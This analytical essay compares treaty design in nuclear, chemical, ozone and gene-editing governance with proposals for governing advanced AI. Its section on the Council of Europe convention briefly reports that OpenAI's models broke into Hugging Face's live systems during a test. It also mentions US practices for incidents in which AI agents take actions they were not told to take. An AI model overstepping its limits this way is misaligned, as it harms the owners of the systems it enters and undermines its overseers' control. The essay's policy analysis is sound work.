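### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on AI in general, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention's rules to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that decides who receives welfare payments (Council of Europe, 2024). For other companies, parties need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

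Each state that joins the Council of Europe's AI convention must declare how it will address the risks from companies' use of AI. It can apply the convention's principles directly to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), these may include voluntary measures. The duty is binding, but a state could try to meet it by encouraging companies to make promises. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires its parties to pass criminal laws.

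The Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" but has not specified them. Most signatories, including the United States and Britain, have not yet made a declaration.

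The exemptions matter as much for advanced AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out, though it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It covers a dual-use system only for uses unrelated to national security, so the same model could be covered in a hospital and exempt in an intelligence agency.

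Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This leaves out most of what concerns the drafters of compute caps, who want to control models before release. The exception for testing might cover the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke into its live systems during a test. But a government would probably have learned only afterwards that the test was dangerous.

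Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called the convention's security exemption a blanket one and argued that the unclear duty on companies undermines legal certainty. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly urged member states to apply the convention fully to private actors when they ratify it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The looser duty probably made it possible for the United States, Japan and Canada to sign a text they helped to negotiate, but a signature is worth less if a country can meet the duty by doing almost nothing.

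The convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, and the Dutch database still listed 21 in late October. The European Union has signed, but none of its 27 member states has signed separately. China and Russia have not signed. Only the European Union has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the Union is not a member. If four more signatories, including three Council members, had ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

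### Promises by AI companies

While governments wait, AI companies have made their own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. Each company chooses its own limits and judges whether it has crossed them.

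Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when it said it would pause training more capable models if their abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now promises to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

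This is the same cheating problem that states face, on a smaller scale. A pause protects the public only if rivals pause too, and a company that pauses alone loses customers and staff. OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's reasoning is a fair argument for a rule that binds everyone. It is also evidence that a company will keep a promise that hurts its business only while it judges the harm acceptable, and that outsiders should not rely on such promises.

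Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would face only bad publicity and the president's displeasure. His displeasure could still matter to companies that rely on federal contracts and export licences, but any consequences would depend on his mood and priorities rather than on law.

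The US government's later steps have followed the same pattern. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions it was not told to take. A new White House office, the Super Intelligence Force, called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. Since the Council of Europe's convention accepts voluntary measures, the United States could ratify it and present the accord as part of its compliance.

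Domestic law can still make companies' promises legally binding. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company may rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did, but must publish the new version with its reasons. Consumer law can also apply to false claims about safety. In October 2026, eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety. The courts have not yet decided these cases.

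### What company support is worth

Supporters of industry involvement think that companies make treaties possible because they know how their plants work and governments listen to them. Two weapons treaties offer some support for this view. American chemical manufacturers helped to design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, then lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997. American drug companies opposed routine visits under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. But American officials also wanted to protect biodefence work, so the comparison doesn't show how much the companies mattered. Supporters also often cite DuPont's eventual backing of limits on ozone-destroying chemicals.

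Chemical companies did not sell nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention required them to fill in forms and admit inspectors, and in return it separated their trade from weapons. Similarly, the firms that support a moratorium on heritable editing make their money treating living patients. A cap on AI training, however, would limit the product that developers sell, so their past support for audits or for a ban on AI-designed pathogens is a poor guide to whether they would accept a cap. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, and Amodei's essay come closer to supporting one, but neither commits a company to stop.

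Critics argue that companies shape the rules in their own favour. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency for powerful AI. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, and that some of its suggestions had been included in the text. Established companies can also gain from strict rules. If audits cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 per cent of its revenue on audits, while one with $10 million would spend 50 per cent.

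How far a rule favours incumbents depends on its design. Licences for all developers would protect the largest, while duties that begin at a high compute threshold fall mainly on them. A cap that applied only to new training would also favour incumbents. They could keep selling models trained with more computing power than the cap allows, but newcomers could not lawfully use as much to train theirs. This advantage would last until better methods made up the difference. Miotti's 2023 draft would have avoided this by also banning the use of existing models above its cap, but the companies that own those models would have a strong reason to oppose that clause.

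Sport shows that influence over enforcement can matter as much as influence over the text. The Olympic movement helped to write a strict anti-doping code, then allowed most of the Russian team into the Rio Games against WADA's advice. The International Olympic Committee said it had to protect athletes who had not cheated. That was a serious reason, but the committee also sells the event. According to the explanatory report on the AI convention, 68 civil-society and industry bodies took part in the talks as observers. Observers can explain how a rule would affect a laboratory, but they have no vote on it. A body that inspects AI companies would need the same knowledge, but it would be safer if the companies had no vote on its findings and no control over its budget.

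## Incentives to join, penalties and withdrawal

A government that limits its companies under a treaty puts them at a disadvantage if other countries stay out. Governments are more willing to accept such limits if members get benefits that outsiders do not, and if cheating or leaving would harm a country more than it helps. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer comes closest to meeting both conditions.

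### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level in 1989, then cut it from that level by a fifth by 1993 and by half by 1998. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and buying abroad.

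Every country benefits from the others' cuts, even if it makes none itself. The protocol's parties used three devices to draw reluctant states in:

- **Delay.** Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had ten extra years to make each cut.
- **Money.** In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.
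- **Trade.** Parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol from 1990, or export to them from 1993. They later stopped importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from those countries. An outsider could escape the ban by showing that it kept to the limits anyway.

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how a trade ban can make a country lose by staying out of a treaty. Suppose, for example, that there are ten similar countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 4 but gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. Trade with each of the other nine is worth 1 to a country. The table shows what the tenth country gets, depending on how many others have joined.

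| Others already in | Joins, no trade ban | Stays out, no trade ban | Joins, trade ban | Stays out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

Without a ban on trade between members and non-members, a country's payoff is 3 higher if it stays out, however many others join. With a ban, joining is better once more than six others have joined, because an outsider then loses more from reduced trade than it saves by staying out. Below that number, the ban discourages countries from joining, since an early member cuts itself off from most of its customers. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled.

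Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the example, nine members that shut out the tenth each lose 1 in trade. Barrett pointed out that they have a reason to accept this loss if production would otherwise move to the outsider and undo their cuts. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992 and is the usual example of a country that the trade rules brought in.

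Ozone was also an unusually easy case. Barrett cites an American government estimate from the time that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, save it almost $1.4 trillion in the long run, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States, the largest consumer, therefore did not need payment or the threat of penalties to act. The trade ban and the fund mattered most for poorer countries, which had less to spend and more urgent problems.

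DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade before it supported an international limit in September 1986. It still opposed a complete phase-out, and its chairman defended that position in a letter to US senators on 4 March 1988. Eleven days later a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and on 24 March the company promised to stop making CFCs.

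DuPont may have moved away from CFCs because of the scientific evidence, or because it expected to profit from substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. It also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave foreign competitors unregulated. The timing of events in 1988 supports the scientific explanation, but the company had resumed research on substitutes in 1986, the year it first accepted limits. Either way, a worldwide rule made the change affordable. An AI developer facing a cap on training has no comparable substitute to sell.

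Parties to the Montreal Protocol can quickly tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. Two thirds of the parties, including a majority of both the developing and the industrial countries, can adjust a chemical's schedule. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Such adjustments moved the end of CFC production in industrial countries to 2000 and then to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

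This procedure would suit a compute cap better than the one for the chemical schedules, though not perfectly. In the six months before an adjustment took effect, a cap would become about 1.7 times looser if developers' methods improved threefold a year, and 2.4 times looser if they improved sixfold. The United States and China would also have to accept that other states could outvote them.

### The nuclear bargain

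Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with it, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states value the IAEA because "they're in it for the carrots". The agency helps them with work ranging from radiotherapy to power stations. Many states also gained security, since a country that gave up the bomb had less reason to fear that its neighbours would build one.

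The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being, and forbids all other members to have any. Indian officials called this nuclear apartheid, and India refused to sign. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under American pressure, nevertheless allowed its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology. By Barrett's logic that was a mistake, because it gave an outsider with nuclear weapons much of what other states had received for renouncing them. Defenders of the decision answered that India was never going to disarm, and that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection.

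States without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, so the promise was not empty, but most of the cuts came from American and Soviet or Russian agreements that have since lapsed. Article VI also sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as start them, but no court can force them to.

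The parties review the NPT about every five years. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The last conference to agree on one was in 2010, according to Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the document forward. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also calls the Iran conflict the primary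 cause of the failure.

Agreement would not have brought disarmament much closer. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut between the first and last drafts, including criticism of larger arsenals, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a call for a new American–Russian treaty. A reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was also removed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five that it was wrong to assume other countries would keep renouncing nuclear weapons if the five did nothing about their own.

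She also noted that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force, as they do whatever happens at a review conference. The next conference is in 2031. The danger is that governments will slowly stop seeing the exchange as fair and so find it easier to leave.

### North Korea and the exit clause

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but nobody has the power to reject the explanation. Some governments would never have joined without such a clause, but it also lets a state acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave with what it has learned and built.

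North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and early the next year the agency asked to inspect two undisclosed sites. North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving notice of withdrawal, but suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors less suited to producing material for bombs. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and cut off the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained.

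The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no penalty until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. China, North Korea's powerful protector, feared that heavy sanctions would bring down its neighbour. Attacking North Korea's reactors would have been dangerous because the country had thousands of guns within range of Seoul.

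Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, writes that there have been many ideas for deterring another withdrawal like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards when North Korea left, has proposed that the Security Council decide in advance how it will respond when a state withdraws after breaking the rules. Suppliers could also make their sales conditional on safeguards that continue after withdrawal. This looks more achievable, because suppliers can write the conditions into contracts without the council. The conditions give a legal claim to the equipment, but someone would still have to retrieve it from the state that withdrew.

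### Iran

Iran has so far stayed in the treaty, and its case shows how penalties can fail even when most governments agree that a state has broken the rules. A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can block it by voting against it. From 2006 the council demanded that Iran halt enrichment and then imposed sanctions, which all five permanent members supported.

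The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions in return for tight limits on enrichment. If a participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block their return.

The United States left the deal in 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits, and restored its own sanctions. Iran had then lost most of what it was supposed to get in return for restraint, and it began to exceed the limits the next year. In August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany used the procedure to bring back the UN sanctions. China and Russia say this was unlawful and that the sanctions lapsed for good that October. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee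 paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that the committee meant to oversee the sanctions had not met in the following year because China and Russia blocked it.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Eight days later the Security Council voted on an American proposal to extend the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions. The proposal received 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The General Assembly must now debate every veto within ten working days, and *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026)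 describes its meeting on this one. The debate obliges a state to defend its veto in public but cannot overturn the veto.

The veto makes a penalty uncertain, and an uncertain penalty deters less. In the earlier example of cheating, a state gained 5 on average before inspectors caught it and then lost 10. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that other states will impose the penalty, the expected loss falls to 4. This is less than the gain of 5, so the state benefits from cheating even though inspections are as effective as before.

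In the months before November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also said the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

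In September an American envoy answered the claim that inspections are too dangerous for the inspectors by pointing out that IAEA inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout a worse war. But Iran has another reason to refuse, because telling the agency where its enriched uranium is might also show Israel and the United States where to strike. A state secretly preparing a bomb would also withhold that information, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The strikes probably set Iran's programme back, but they also made it harder to tell by how much.

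Iran could still withdraw from the NPT, as North Korea did. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security commission, said on 23 November that withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the state, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, has argued against withdrawal. He thinks that if Iran left to build a bomb, it would lose legal and diplomatic protection and invite attack before it had a weapon that could deter one. This argument would be less persuasive to a government that believed it could build a bomb quickly and in secret.

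### Syria

The Syrian case shows that a credible threat of force can push a state to join a treaty and give up weapons, but that the effect can soon fade. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Within a month, Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan agreed between Washington and Moscow. By the following summer, it had shipped out its declared stockpile.

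In September 2013 the Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke its promises. When investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns, Russia and China vetoed sanctions. After investigators also blamed Syria for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The United States bombed Syrian targets without the council's approval in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018.

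No member of the OPCW has a veto. In 2018 its members voted to let its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. This was a very mild penalty for gassing civilians. Still, an organisation that can name a violator over the objections of the violator's allies gives other governments a basis for their own sanctions. A future AI agency would need at least this power.

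### Treaties that ended

No higher authority could enforce arms treaties between the United States and Russia. If one side breached a treaty, the other's main way to penalize it was to stop complying too, which could end the treaty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile within the banned range, which Russia denied. After years of complaining without result, the United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The United States also wanted to leave because China, which had never been a party, had built many such missiles. The only penalty the withdrawal imposed on Russia was that the United States could now build the same weapons,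 and Russia was no longer bound by the ban either.

New START expired in February 2026 under its own terms. It took effect in 2011 and gave the United States and Russia until February 2018 to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 each. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. It later offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended. Flatoff and Kimball report that Russia and China were still urging Washington to consider the offer at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May. European Leadership Network's *Stop the bleeding* (2024) had warned that this could be the first review conference in over 50 years to meet without any limit on the nuclear powers' stockpiles.

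A treaty with an expiry date is easier for a cautious government to sign, but its members must agree again to keep it in force, perhaps when relations are at their worst. If a treaty has no expiry date, whoever ends it has to take the blame, though neither kind of treaty can restrain a state that has decided it is better off without limits.

### What members of an AI treaty could gain

Three things have attracted most attention as rewards for restraint in AI: chips, access to models, and research on safety.

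Controls on AI chips come closest to the trade rules on ozone. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let only parties own or operate the AI chips that need supervision, so a country that stayed out would lose its supply. Scher and colleagues likewise expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract most other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and to use sanctions where that was not enough. This could be a strong reason to join for a country that has to import its chips, but it would not bring in the countries that matter most. If the United States stayed out, it would keep its own chip designers and probably most of its suppliers, and a ban on trade with it would hurt the members more than it hurt the United States. If China stayed out, it would lose foreign chips, but American controls already deny it the best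 ones. The ban therefore cannot work until these countries have joined for some other reason.

Offering access to AI models resembles offering help with nuclear power. CyberScoop describes a proposal by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, under which countries that accepted controls would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful work such as scientific research. Robichaud doubted that this would be much of an incentive. A nuclear power station takes knowledge and capital that many countries lack, whereas AI companies already want to sell to almost everyone. Access would be valuable only if members had something that outsiders could neither buy nor copy. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that anyone can download many models one generation behind the best. A treaty that halted the training of better models would leave members with nothing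 newer to offer, so access would be an incentive only if the treaty also restricted the models already on sale.

Klyman and Piliero suggest that rivals share safety technology. They say the United States did this with the Soviet Union when it shared the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority. Each side benefits if the other's weapons cannot go off by mistake. This makes safety research easy to share, but withholding it from a violator would be useless as a penalty because the state doing so would make itself less safe. Some safety research also helps developers build better products. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some respects and more useful in general, so a government might hesitate to share the results with a competitor.

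A fund might do more than any of these to bring in poorer countries. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries paid for new refrigerator factories, and a similar fund could pay for supervised data centres, training and computing time. Most of these countries would give up little by joining, since they cannot train frontier models. Their membership would matter mainly because companies could no longer move chips there to escape the agreement's rules.

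None of these rewards would compensate a great power for what it might think it was losing. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology they saw as very important for their security and had no military substitute for. A treaty could offer the United States or China nothing better than the other's restraint. Washington and Moscow gave each other the same reward, which was worth having only while each believed the other was complying.

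### Penalties in the draft AI treaties

Some proposed penalties resemble those in domestic law. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to seize illicit chips and fine data centres that break the limits. These penalties could work against a company, but a government would be very unlikely to fine itself for a training run it had approved.

MIRI's draft treaty goes much further. Before using force against a state, parties would normally try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They could skip these steps in an emergency. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XII* then permits force, up to military strikes, under several conditions:

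- The state that attacks must have credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence or is about to.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- It may not serve to change a government, take territory or extract resources.
- The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, as soon as security permits.
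- The treaty's council reviews the action and can respond if it was unjustified.

The case for such a clause is that a fine would not deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant, and that, if the drafters are right about the danger, a successful violation would leave nobody to punish. A government that shared the drafters' fear might attack with or without a treaty. If the conditions were published, its rival could at least know in advance what would provoke an attack and what would end it.

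The conditions are weaker than they look because any party can judge the evidence for itself, and the council examines it only after an attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, on evidence their governments presented as solid. Evidence about AI would probably be harder to judge, because the same data centre can run both harmless services and a forbidden training run. The rule against using an attack as a pretext would depend on the attacking state's honesty.

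A strike might also fail to stop the project, because engineers and copies of the model can move even if the chips are destroyed. After the attacks on Iran, the IAEA could no longer account for uranium it had measured only days before, and a finished model would be far easier to hide. Above all, the threat is not credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence. Few governments would bomb a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, because a nuclear power might retaliate. Force would be used mainly against weaker states, which would see the agreement as another treaty with two classes of member.

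Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require a departing state to first give up its chip clusters and chip-making machines, so that it could not leave with what it acquired as a member, as North Korea did. This would work for a state that left openly and cooperated, but North Korea's first step was to expel the inspectors. If another state did the same, the remaining parties would have to decide whether to use force, with no more certainty about its chips than the IAEA has about Iran's uranium. The clause may also deter states from joining, because a government that feared being trapped in a bad agreement would want to be able to leave with its industry intact, as most other arms treaties allow.

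### Enhancement

A state that allows heritable genome editing does not threaten its neighbours in the way that a state with a secret weapons programme does, so other governments would have little reason to risk a trade war over it, let alone armed conflict. No proposed enhancement treaty contains anything like Article XII of the AI draft, and none should. A party to the Oviedo Convention can withdraw on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

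Trade limits would be hard to design. A ban on CFCs could cover the gas and the refrigerators that contained it, but laboratories developing treatments for patients routinely use the same enzymes and guide molecules needed to edit an embryo. Refusing to sell them to a country that permitted edited babies would mostly hurt its cancer and sickle cell research. Denying edited children citizenship or inheritance rights would punish them for a decision they had no part in.

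Penalties aimed at companies and professionals make more sense. A medicines regulator could refuse to deal with a company that had started a pregnancy with an edited embryo abroad, and the company would lose access to a large market for its other treatments. Universities and research funders could exclude the scientists involved, and journals could decline their papers. These penalties would deter a firm that also wanted to sell gene therapies, but would have little effect on one that sold only embryo editing to wealthy clients and whose investors did not mind its reputation.

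Sport can offer a better reward, the chance to host the Olympics. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, the Olympic movement should accept bids for the Games only from countries that have ratified UNESCO's anti-doping convention. Governments want to host the Games, the convention's duties are light, and nearly all governments have joined. No institution in medicine can offer governments a reward they want as much.

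The nearest equivalent to the nuclear bargain would offer countries gene therapy for living patients in return for banning heritable editing. The first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, approved in the United States in 2023, had a list price of $2.2 million, and most babies with the disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa. A fund that made such treatments affordable would be worth a great deal to Nigeria, for example, and would weaken one medical argument for editing embryos. But it would reward countries that were unlikely to break the ban. The start-ups that want to edit embryos are American and have rich backers, and a government hoping to attract their clinics would not give up the business for cheaper sickle cell treatment.

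The temptation to cheat is also small. A country that hosted a clinic offering heritable editing might gain some fees and medical tourists, but also a lot of bad publicity. A modest penalty could outweigh the gains, so a weak treaty on heritable editing might hold where an equally weak one on AI would not. The incentives would change considerably if editing became a safe and cheap way to prevent common diseases, because a government that joined would then be asking its own citizens to forgo that protection.

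## Whether past treaties changed what states did

A government can comply fully with a treaty that hasn't changed its behaviour. A landlocked country, for example, could easily comply with a ban on submarines. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996 against colleagues who took high compliance as proof that treaties work. They judged a treaty by its "depth", meaning how much it changes what states do, and suspected that many treaties with high compliance were shallow. Measuring depth requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty, and for dual-use technologies those estimates are rough.

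### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic review of research on treaties in every field. It borrowed its methods from medicine, where researchers pool many trials of the same drug. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, but only 82 gave enough detail to pool, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

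The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so to compare the results, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect. Some results were the opposite of what the treaty intended. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

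The team also tested four design features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. The team had planned this comparison in the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But states accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so an enforcement clause may partly reflect commitment rather than cause it.

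Treaties negotiated among few countries were more effective than those with hundreds of participants. Effects were also largest around signature, much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty took legal force. Hoffman and Poirier think this shows that negotiating a treaty changes governments' attitudes more than its legal force does. If so, the Council of Europe's AI convention may already have had most of its effect, although it is not yet in force. The timing could also mean that governments sign treaties when they are changing their policies anyway.

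The review is much weaker evidence on arms treaties than its title suggests. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out nearly all American arms agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia. The effects of the large arms treaties are also hard to measure, because almost every state has joined and few are left for comparison. Only four UN members are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan), and they are not typical states.

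Z-statistics also depend on the amount of data. If two treaties have the same effect but one study has 100 times as many observations, its Z-statistic will be about ten times as large unless the analysts correct for this. Trade economists have figures for thousands of pairs of countries every year, while very few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. The lack of a significant effect on security therefore doesn't show that security treaties have no effect. The result on enforcement should still concern anyone drafting an agreement that requires reporting but has no penalties.

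### Did the nuclear treaty stop the bomb?

More than 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. These figures don't show whether the treaty changed what states did, because a government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by joining. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the think tank CSIS, explains why the effect is hard to measure. Some governments join with no interest in a bomb, while others want one but join under pressure from allies and are then hindered by inspections. Researchers cannot tell them apart, because a state that wants a bomb has every reason to hide it. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

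Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to measure the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared similar members and non-members. According to CSIS, they put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If these are chances of starting a programme, and they stay constant, the chance of starting one within ten years is about 50 per cent for non-members and 11 per cent for members. A hidden difference between the two groups would have to be large to reverse that result, but a difference in how much governments secretly wanted a bomb might be large enough.

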